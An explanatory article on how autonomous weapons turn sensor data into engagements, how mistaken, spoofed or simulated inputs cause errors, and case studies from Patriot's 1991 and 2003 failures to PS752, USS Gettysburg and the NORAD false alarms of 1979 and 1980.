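# Autonomous weapons, false or simulated inputs, and the real-time checking of battlefield context

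## What an autonomous weapon senses and how it comes to fire

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages (uses force against) targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, mainly guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer sensors and software allow drones to search for vehicles on land in much the same way.

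An autonomous weapon gets information about the battlefield only from its own sensors, its data links, and what its operators loaded before launch. All three can be wrong. A sensor can malfunction, an enemy can transmit a false signal, and simulated data meant for an exercise can reach a system with live ammunition. How much harm results depends on the steps between receiving the data and firing, and on whether a person takes part in any of them.

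### Who selects the target

The US military classifies these weapons by who selects the target, and many participants in the wider debate use its categories but disagree about their exact boundaries. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon with a person monitoring it who can stop an engagement.

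The usual example of a semi-autonomous weapon, also given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is the fire-and-forget missile. A crew picks a tank and launches, and the missile homes in on its own. If the missile locks on only after launch, as some do, the crew has to time and aim the shot so that the chosen tank is probably the only target in the area the seeker will search. If a bus drives into that area, the missile is still classified as semi-autonomous, but the crew's choice no longer determines what it hits.

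The best-known supervised weapon is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that it entered service in 1980, that more than twenty states besides the United States have since adopted it, and that it runs the whole cycle from search to kill assessment without operator input. The crew can still cancel or suspend its fire. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can also select and engage targets under defined conditions. The next section covers Patriot's accidents.

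Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving on a target. It searches for emissions from enemy radars and attacks the radar it finds, with no human supervising it or approving the dive.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, counts even mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It excludes software that only recommends targets to a human. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would count software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

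A label is also a limited guide to how a weapon operates in the field, because the same hardware can run in several ways. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives two examples. The American firm Anduril builds Altius drones that can find and track targets on their own, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. STM, the maker of the Turkish Kargu-2, says a human carries out the drone's strikes, but a UN report of 2021 described its use in Libya with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes.

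### From sensor reading to engagement

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition with a camera and a heat sensor. It is programmed to attack enemy army trucks inside a square ten kilometres on a side for the next hour. Real designs differ in detail, but the process has five steps.

The weapon's sensors first convert light, heat, sound, radar echoes or radio emissions into measurements, such as pixel values or a bearing and a range. Software then has to infer whether something is a truck or an enemy, because no sensor measures either. A false input can enter at the sensor through a dirty lens, a stray reflection, or an enemy transmitter that imitates a genuine echo. It can also enter just behind the sensor, if a test generator feeds the processor readings of things that do not exist.

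The software then joins successive measurements into a track, its running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. A common method is to predict where the object should be, compare that with the new reading, and move the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the truck was at the 1,000-metre mark a second ago, moving at 12 metres a second, so its predicted position is now 1,012 metres. If the camera puts it at 1,020 metres and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 1,016 metres. With a high K, the estimate follows a turning truck closely but also moves almost all the way to a false reading. Lowering K reduces the effect of a false reading but makes the estimate lag behind the turn, so no setting avoids both problems.

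A track can be wrong even when every measurement is right. When an ambulance passes an army truck, the software may attach the ambulance's readings to the truck's track and so label the ambulance "army truck". Many systems also accept tracks from other units over a data link. These tracks arrive without the measurements behind them, so the receiving weapon has little to check them against.

In the third step, the software compares the track with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The ICRC's examples include the shape, the infrared or radar signature, and the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The software then outputs a match or no match, often by comparing a score with a threshold that someone set in advance. The profile itself may be the false input if it is out of date or if civilians drive the same model of truck.

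How often an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target depends as much on its surroundings as on its accuracy. As an invented but plausible example, suppose the square contains 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them enemy army trucks, and the weapon's target profile matches 90 per cent of the army trucks and 2 per cent of the other vehicles. It will match 9 army trucks and about 20 other vehicles, so roughly two in three matches will be wrong. If the square contained only army trucks, the same profile would produce no false matches. This is one reason militaries have mostly kept autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and to targets such as missiles, radars and warships.

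Next the software checks the limits that the commander set. The Department of Defense requires its weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get further input from an operator. The munition in the example uses the track's position, its own position, the clock and the stored boundary to permit or refuse an attack. If a false satellite-navigation signal shifts the weapon's estimate of its own position by three kilometres, the square it enforces on the ground also shifts by three kilometres. A mistyped coordinate can shift the square in the same way.

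The last step is the engagement. Once the weapon has permission to attack, it uses live sensor data to guide its dive, then explodes. In these final seconds, the seeker can shift from the truck to a hotter or larger object beside it, or to a decoy. A weapon that can fire again, such as Phalanx, then assesses whether it destroyed the target. If it gets this wrong, it either wastes ammunition on wreckage or stops firing at a missile that is still incoming.

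The steps run in sequence, but they are not separate confirmations that there is a truck. The boundary check tests only whether a track lies inside the square.

### What the object is, and whether it may be attacked

Suppose everything works. The camera is clean, the track is accurate, the profile matches, and the truck is inside the square before the hour runs out. The truck belongs to the enemy army, but since this morning it has been carrying wounded soldiers to a field hospital.

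The weapon has correctly identified the object as an army truck, but whether the truck may be attacked here and now is a separate question, and the answer has changed. The law protects wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting and a vehicle that an army has assigned solely to moving them. Context means the facts, beyond the type of object, that determine whether it may be attacked: the truck's present job, who is near it, and what has happened since launch.

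Better sensors help with identifying a target far more than with judging its context. A sharper camera will distinguish an army truck from a delivery van at a greater distance, and it may detect a red cross on the roof if there is one and the designers provided for it. But the only evidence that the truck is carrying wounded people may be a radio message or an observer's report of stretchers being loaded. The ICRC believes autonomous weapons struggle to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it raised the danger to them again in August (ICRC, 2026).

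The ICRC sees special difficulty with objects that become targets only through their use or intended use, such as a civilian lorry carrying shells. A military truck poses a different difficulty, because it starts out as a target and can stop being one. An incoming missile cannot stop being a target, which partly explains why missile defence was the easy case for autonomy.

Information about context also goes out of date. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Existing US definitions leave unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The problem is worse with the loitering munition, because its operator never saw a particular truck. As Sari points out, "target selection"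 can cover both the operator's choice of a category and the machine's discovery of one member of it. The operator chose army trucks as a category, but no person chose the particular truck the munition finds. Nobody has therefore settled the question of context for that truck, unless somebody did so beforehand for every truck that might turn up.

### Wrong inputs and the errors they cause

The weapon lacks information about the wounded in the truck. A weapon can also have false information, and the remedy depends on where that information came from.

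A mistaken input is wrong data, such as a mistyped coordinate, that comes from a fault, a setting or chance, with no intent to deceive. Better maintenance helps, and so does a second sensor of a different type, since the two sensors seldom fail in the same way at the same time.

A spoofed input is a false signal that an enemy sends and the receiver accepts as genuine. Jamming hides the genuine signal in noise. It usually leaves a detectable gap in the receiver's data, and designers can program a response to that gap, whereas spoofed data look normal. A second sensor helps less against spoofing than against chance faults, because an enemy who knows about it can try to deceive both sensors. An enemy may also deceive a weapon without sending any signal, for example by placing an inflatable dummy in a field.

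A simulated input is data that someone generated for training, an exercise or a test. It can mislead a weapon without an equipment fault or a hostile act. The data may be perfectly formatted and entirely plausible, because they were made to look real. The Department of Defense's open-ended list of causes of weapon failure includes human error, software errors, jamming, spoofing and decoys, but it does not name exercise data in a live system.

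All of these lead to one of two errors: the weapon fires when it should not, or it fails to fire when it should. The first gets most of the attention, and the term for it in US policy is "unintended engagement". The second can kill just as many people. If a ship's gun classifies a real missile as a false echo or as part of a drill, the ship may be lost. Reducing one error makes the other more likely. Raising the score that a track must reach to count as a match will spare some ambulances but also let some missiles through, and the right setting for a ship under attack is wrong for a drone over a road. The US policy allows for this trade-off, since its aim of minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

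### Why lost radio links favour autonomy

A person watching the video feed might have noticed the stretchers. The main military argument for removing that person is that remotely piloted drones depend on a radio link, which enemies jam. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal engagements, concedes that this is the strongest operational argument against its position, because a drone without autonomy goes inert when it loses its link. According to Just Security, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can keep operating where radio control fails and can reportedly select and engage targets by itself.

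A lost link is a stronger reason to let a weapon finish an attack alone than to let it choose whom to attack. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, while software could keep the drones on course if the signal dropped. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue an already selected target after losing the connection. Full autonomy is justified only when the operator cannot select the target before the link is lost, as with a mobile radar or a truck that has not yet come into view.

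Those are also the cases in which context is least settled at launch. The US policy's fallback is for the weapon to break off or ask an operator. If it cannot reach an operator, it can only break off, and it will do that only if its software detects that something is wrong. Jamming therefore cuts out the supervisor and leaves the weapon relying on inputs that the same enemy may be able to spoof. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar point about the missing human fail-safe, and the group's policy aims do not weaken the reasoning here, since both sides start from the same fact.

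### Programmed rules and trained models

Older systems such as Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, run on rules that programmers wrote. A simplified rule might class an object as a missile if it is closing on the ship, faster than a set speed and below a set height. The same input always gives the same output, and after an accident engineers can find the condition in the code that the sensor data met. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) places Harpy in this older class and calls such weapons predictable.

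That is true of the software but only partly true of the result. A rule-based weapon will fire on a good enough false signal every time, as its programmers specified. Tracing the error helps them repair the rule afterwards, but it doesn't help anyone hit by the first shot.

Developers train a model to recognise trucks by showing it many labelled images, while a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for "truck", so the model may learn the outline of the vehicle, or it may rely partly on the trees behind most of the vehicles in the images. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, a kind of failure that a later section examines. The model can still give a wrong answer a high score, so a score threshold offers poor protection.

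A designer can combine the two, using a trained model to match the profile and written rules to enforce the boundary and the time limit. After a bad strike by such a weapon, an investigator could establish that the truck was inside the square at 14:05 and that the model gave it a score of 0.93, but would find it much harder to learn why the model gave that score.

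## Sensor and software errors in air defence systems

When an air defence weapon destroys the wrong aircraft or lets a missile through, a government usually investigates, and these inquiries give the best evidence of what happens when a weapon gets wrong data that no enemy has planted. People took part in most of the firing decisions described below, so the cases are better evidence about bad data than about full autonomy. (The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had accurate data and misread it, which is a different problem.)

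### A clock error at Dhahran, 1991

The US Army designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles. It expected each battery (a radar, a control station and eight launchers) to run for a few hours and then move. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriot against Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound, and left batteries running in one place for days.

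On 25 February a Scud hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported 97 wounded and said that no Patriots had fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the system's computer handled time.

When the radar first detects something that might be a Scud, the software predicts where the object should appear next and draws a window, called the range gate, around that point. An echo inside the window confirms that the object is a Scud. The software discards echoes outside it, so a measurement too far from the prediction never reaches the tracking formula given earlier.

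The prediction depends on the clock, which counts tenths of a second as a whole number. To get seconds, the software has to multiply the count by 0.1. Binary notation cannot hold 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation cannot hold one third exactly, and the computer had only 24 bits for each number, so it cut off the remaining digits. GAO does not print the stored value, but its table of errors fits a number cut after 23 binary places:

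stored value = 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

error per tick = 0.1 − 0.0999999046 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

The battery had been running for about 100 hours. That is 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, so the accumulated error was:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

This agrees with the 0.3433 seconds in GAO's table. GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second. At that speed the error moves the range gate by about 575 metres, but the table lists 687 metres. The figures differ because the table's rows fit a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, which GAO does not state. Either shift would put the target outside the range gate. According to the table, that happens after about 20 hours, when the shift is 137 metres, and both figures are more than four times that.

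The software therefore searched for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky and could not track it, so the battery did not fire. The Scud killed 28 people, compared with three killed by the two mistaken Patriot shots of 2003.

The Army knew about the fault two weeks beforehand. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders refused to do the same, fearing that the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data that showed the range gate shifting by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate the shift reaches 50 per cent after 20 hours, at which point Patriot can no longer track a Scud. Army officials did not calculate this, because they assumed that American crews never ran the system for so long.

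The US Army corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on 16 February 1991. Five days later it sent users a message warning of "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told the crew how often to do it.

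### The RAF Tornado, March 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms. When the US Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance ruled out automatic mode because the programmed rules worked poorly in ambiguous situations. That changed because of ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to work through each engagement. Hawley, who worked on air defence for more than 35 years, much of that time as a US Army psychologist, thinks the Army came out of the Gulf War trusting automatic mode far too much. He had warned against it in 1992, so he is not neutral, but later inquiries support much of his account.

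In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming directly at the crew. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired a missile, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

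The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, does not report any fault in the radar's measurements. The Tornado was flying in a way that met the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were too broad because Patriot's programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

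The missing reply was a different kind of false input. Coalition aircraft carried two relevant types of IFF, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment had passed a ground test before the crew started the engines, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission.

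The board thought the IFF had most likely lost power in a way that the cockpit might not display. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and they were set correctly. The RAF had procedures for an aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the failure. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the engagement.

Accounts of the firing mode differ. Breaking Defense (2017) wrote that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while the British summary says that the crew launched the missile. The board's version deserves more weight because the board saw witness statements from both countries. The summary lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, by which it means that the battery had no link of its own to battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States,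 so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have led the crew to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without working IFF.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms.

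The software's labelling of the Tornado as a missile also changed which rules applied. A Patriot battery commander quoted in FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* explained that a crew could not engage an unknown aircraft in a flight corridor, even if its IFF had failed. But the crew was now following the rules for self-defence against missiles, which allowed it to fire.

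American and British investigators emphasised different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found that the air defence crew had followed existing procedures. The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with its rules of engagement, but it counted those rules, the classification criteria and the training among eight contributory factors. The British list explains more, because a failed transponder accounts for the missing reply but not for why a descending jet matched the profile of a missile.

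### The Navy F/A-18, April 2003

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. According to Hawley, batteries left their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could still classify and track targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains how this could happen: when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile trajectory, or "ghost track". Patriots had also detected and fired at false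 targets in the 1991 war. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* treated those cases separately from the false alarms of missile attack, of which it counted at least 60.

According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing Central Command's summary of its investigation, one battery told the air defence command centre it had detected an Iraqi missile, and the centre designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Everyone involved became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

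The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of the flight, the missile's own seeker switched on to search for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

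The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley, who led the Army's own study of how operators had used Patriot, explains how an order to prepare could have the effect of an order to fire. The two accounts disagree about what the director intended but agree that the engagement followed his centre's order. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley writes that a later Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, which Hawley considers undeserved.

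Standby required a human action before each shot, but this was a safeguard only as long as the person taking that action knew which mode the software was in. The director either did not know the mode or did not remember it.

### What went wrong with Patriot in 2003

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reported that Patriot also destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* counts 11 engagements by US units, so two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

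Patriot seldom made mistakes, even though that share of wrong targets is high. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine enemy missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If each flight counts as one chance to make a mistake, Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 chances. The real number of chances was higher, because about 60 batteries covered the same airspace and each flight might pass several of them. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The share of wrong targets was high for the same reason as in the earlier example of the army trucks.

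The board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air defence units shared what they saw far less well than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its third criticism was that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

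*Machine Failing* argues that more control probably would not have helped much, because even experienced operators would have had very little time or information with which to overrule the software. It mainly blames how the Army bought the system. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. The paper concedes that the ghost tracks were harder to foresee.

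The F/A-18 shootdown supports this argument, because commanders had added an extra human step after the Tornado shootdown and that step failed. The Tornado case is less clear. A crew with a link to headquarters and training in false alarms might well have held fire long enough, but tighter criteria or a working transponder would have saved the aircraft whatever the crew did.

After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for controllers to approve a shot, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. The Army later improved the software and the radio links, and it now teaches operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes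 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Flight PS752 and a launcher with the wrong heading

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 about five minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Binnie (2020) identifies the weapon as probably a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle with its own radar and missiles, which NATO countries call the SA-15. A human operator fired it and no software selected the airliner, but the case is relevant here because of the data the operator had.

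The crew had moved the unit and had not correctly reset its orientation. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) gives the error as 107 degrees, citing Iran's first report. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by the Forensic Team that Canada appointed, uses 105 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the launcher, in the direction of the airport. Southeast is a bearing of about 135 degrees, and adding 105 gives 240 degrees, or southwest. The climbing airliner therefore looked like something arriving from the direction of Iraq.

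This kind of error is hard to notice from inside the vehicle because it rotates every object on the display by the same angle, leaving their distances, heights, speeds and positions relative to one another unchanged. The crew could have discovered it only by comparing the display with something outside, such as the known position of the airport.

WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) gives Iran's account of what happened next. The operator reported the object to his command as a threat and got no answer. He did not recognise it as a passenger aircraft, and he fired without the order that Iranian procedure required. The Forensic Team adds that he saw the first missile fail to destroy the target and then launched a second. He could have reconsidered between the two launches, but his display still had the same error.

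Iran blames the operator. The Forensic Team argues that this understates his commanders' responsibility. It thinks the 105-degree error should have been obvious to them, because the unit had to contact them before firing and had very probably done so about earlier departures from the same airport. Iran's civil-military coordination centre also had access to correct civilian radar and flight data for PS752, according to the Forensic Team's *Command and Control Failures*, and Iran has not explained how that centre was related to the unit that fired.

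The evidence for the misalignment is weaker than the evidence for the Patriot faults because it comes from Iran. The Forensic Team accepts that misalignment was likely, but finds parts of Iran's account hard to believe, including the claim that the system spent more than an hour on standby or inactive while Iran's air defences were supposedly on high alert. Iran has also not explained why moving the system a short distance would have made its heading wrong.

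### The F/A-18 that USS Gettysburg shot down

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one F/A-18F jet and narrowly missed another as they returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the people in Gettysburg's combat information centre mistook the jet they shot down for another anti-ship missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the jet's crew thought the ship's missile was meant for a Houthi weapon until it changed course towards them. Janes quotes the Navy's statement that there were no casualties or major injuries.

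The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. A new watch had come on duty in the combat information centre while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members did not know the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. In the Tornado case, the suspect equipment was in the aircraft instead, but in both cases the people deciding whether to fire could not rely on IFF to identify friendly aircraft.

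The crew also lacked other information. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, watchstanders were unsure which identification functions were working, and reports of failures did not reach the decision-makers in a usable form. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage shortly before the incident so that a helicopter could land. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that by the time commanders realised they might be firing on their own side, it was too late to call off the attack.

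The investigators criticised the captain's judgement despite the faulty equipment. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy named three contributing causes: too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on board who challenge a mistaken decision. The captain had acted on a false identification, as had the Patriot crew of March 2003, but American investigators found that the Patriot crew had acted within its procedures.

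At least one more serious case has occurred since. During Iranian missile and drone attacks across the Middle East, US Central Command reported that apparent friendly fire had brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait and that their crews had ejected. The Gentle Light's *Iranian Drones and Missiles Challenge U.S. Forces' Defenses*, which cites the announcement, gives no cause, so the losses cannot yet be used as evidence about bad data.

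### Why later checks missed the errors

In each of these systems, the first wrong reading went through further steps before the outcome, and none of them stopped the error. The later steps mostly used the earlier result without rechecking it. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which did not show how well the track fit the classification criteria or how broad those criteria were. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so if the crew then took that silence as a separate sign that the symbol was right, it counted the same evidence twice.

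In the F/A-18 case, the operators treated the second battery's report as independent of the first, but if *Machine Failing* is right about the ghost tracks, it was not. Suppose that a Patriot radar produces a false missile track on one flight in 1,000. If two radars err independently, both will be wrong about the same flight only once in a million flights, so a second report is strong confirmation. If they produce the false track together by interfering with each other, both will be wrong on about one flight in 1,000, and the second report adds almost nothing.

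More communication is therefore only a partial answer. The Tornado battery needed its headquarters' picture of the airspace, and the operator in Tehran needed civilian flight data. Each would have added evidence from a different source. The batteries near Karbala were in contact with their command centre, but they and the centre shared the same mistake.

The lack of an IFF reply misled people because it has several possible causes that look the same from the ground. The aircraft may be hostile, its transponder may have lost power, the battery may lack the right codes, or the interrogating equipment may be broken. The Tornado's crew had no warning of the fault, and the new watch on Gettysburg did not know about a fault in their own ship. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF response with a controller after take-off, and that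 the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. These measures let aircrew discover that their IFF is not working and ask for help, but a battery on the ground still cannot tell why a particular aircraft has not replied.

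## Simulated data taken for real, and real systems taken for a simulation

The ghost tracks in Iraq came from real radar pulses, but the missile attack that NORAD officers saw in November 1979 came entirely from test data. Such data are harder to doubt than a ghost track because programmers write them to look like a real attack. The officers could still disprove the attack within minutes because sensor data also reached the people in charge by a second route.

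### A test attack on live displays, 1979

In 1979 the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, collected satellite and radar reports in computers under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The computers turned these reports into warnings for other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers. NORAD was still bringing a new computer system into service, and its programmers tested the software with simulated attacks. They had no separate site for this, so they used a test computer that staff could connect to the live system.

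Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, displays at Cheyenne Mountain, the Pentagon and a reserve command centre in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, rejects that story. Software simulating a Soviet attack was running to test the new computers, and its output somehow reached the regular warning display.

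Nobody established how this happened. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Smith, in the US military article *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, writes that the testers ran the scenario on the operational system instead of the off-line backup the plan called for. But Smith also writes that commanders notified the president and began preparing nuclear forces, which contradicts the records from the time.

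The military acted on the warning before anyone had checked it. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president on board. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president.

In a report to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how the staff had ruled out an attack (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). SAC and the Pentagon received critical sensor data directly as well as through NORAD, and within a minute officers there had noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working, and they detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Brown put the time from first alarm to firm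 conclusion at under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time to NORAD's formal assessment at eight minutes, although the test data had been on the live side of the system for only three.

Brown thought the episode showed that human judgement could override computer mistakes. It did, but the officers were also lucky in where the false data entered. The simulated attack entered at the computers that combined the sensors' reports, so the direct lines from the sensors still carried accurate data. If someone had fed in the same scenario at the sensors, the direct lines would have carried it too. An autonomous weapon that gets its tracks over a single data link has only the equivalent of NORAD's display, without the direct lines the officers had.

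Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, tells a well-known story in his memoirs in which a 3 a.m. telephone call wakes Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brzezinski is a minute from calling the president when he learns that the reported attack is false. A 3 a.m. call does not fit an alarm shortly before 9 a.m., but it would fit the alarm of 3 June 1980, described below, much better.

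After the November alarm, the Pentagon banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. NORAD then opened a separate test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain for $16 million, according to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Since nobody knew how the data had reached the main system, separating the two systems made more sense than repairing a suspected fault.

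### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and then it showed land-based missiles. Some time later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

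*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, traced the false alert to a message that NORAD sent continuously to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the message replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's staff were puzzled when SAC called because they had no display of what their own equipment was sending.

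The fault could make a test message look like a real warning only because both used the same format, although nobody had simulated an attack this time.

The officers gave three reasons for disbelieving the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. A well-made simulation would pass the last two checks, because its designers give it a plausible sequence and every post can receive the same version, as happened in 1979. Of the three checks, only the comparison with the sensors would have shown that both alarms were false.

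Some reactions continued after the staff had found that the warning was false. The Pacific airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the conference had already started the procedure that included its departure. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

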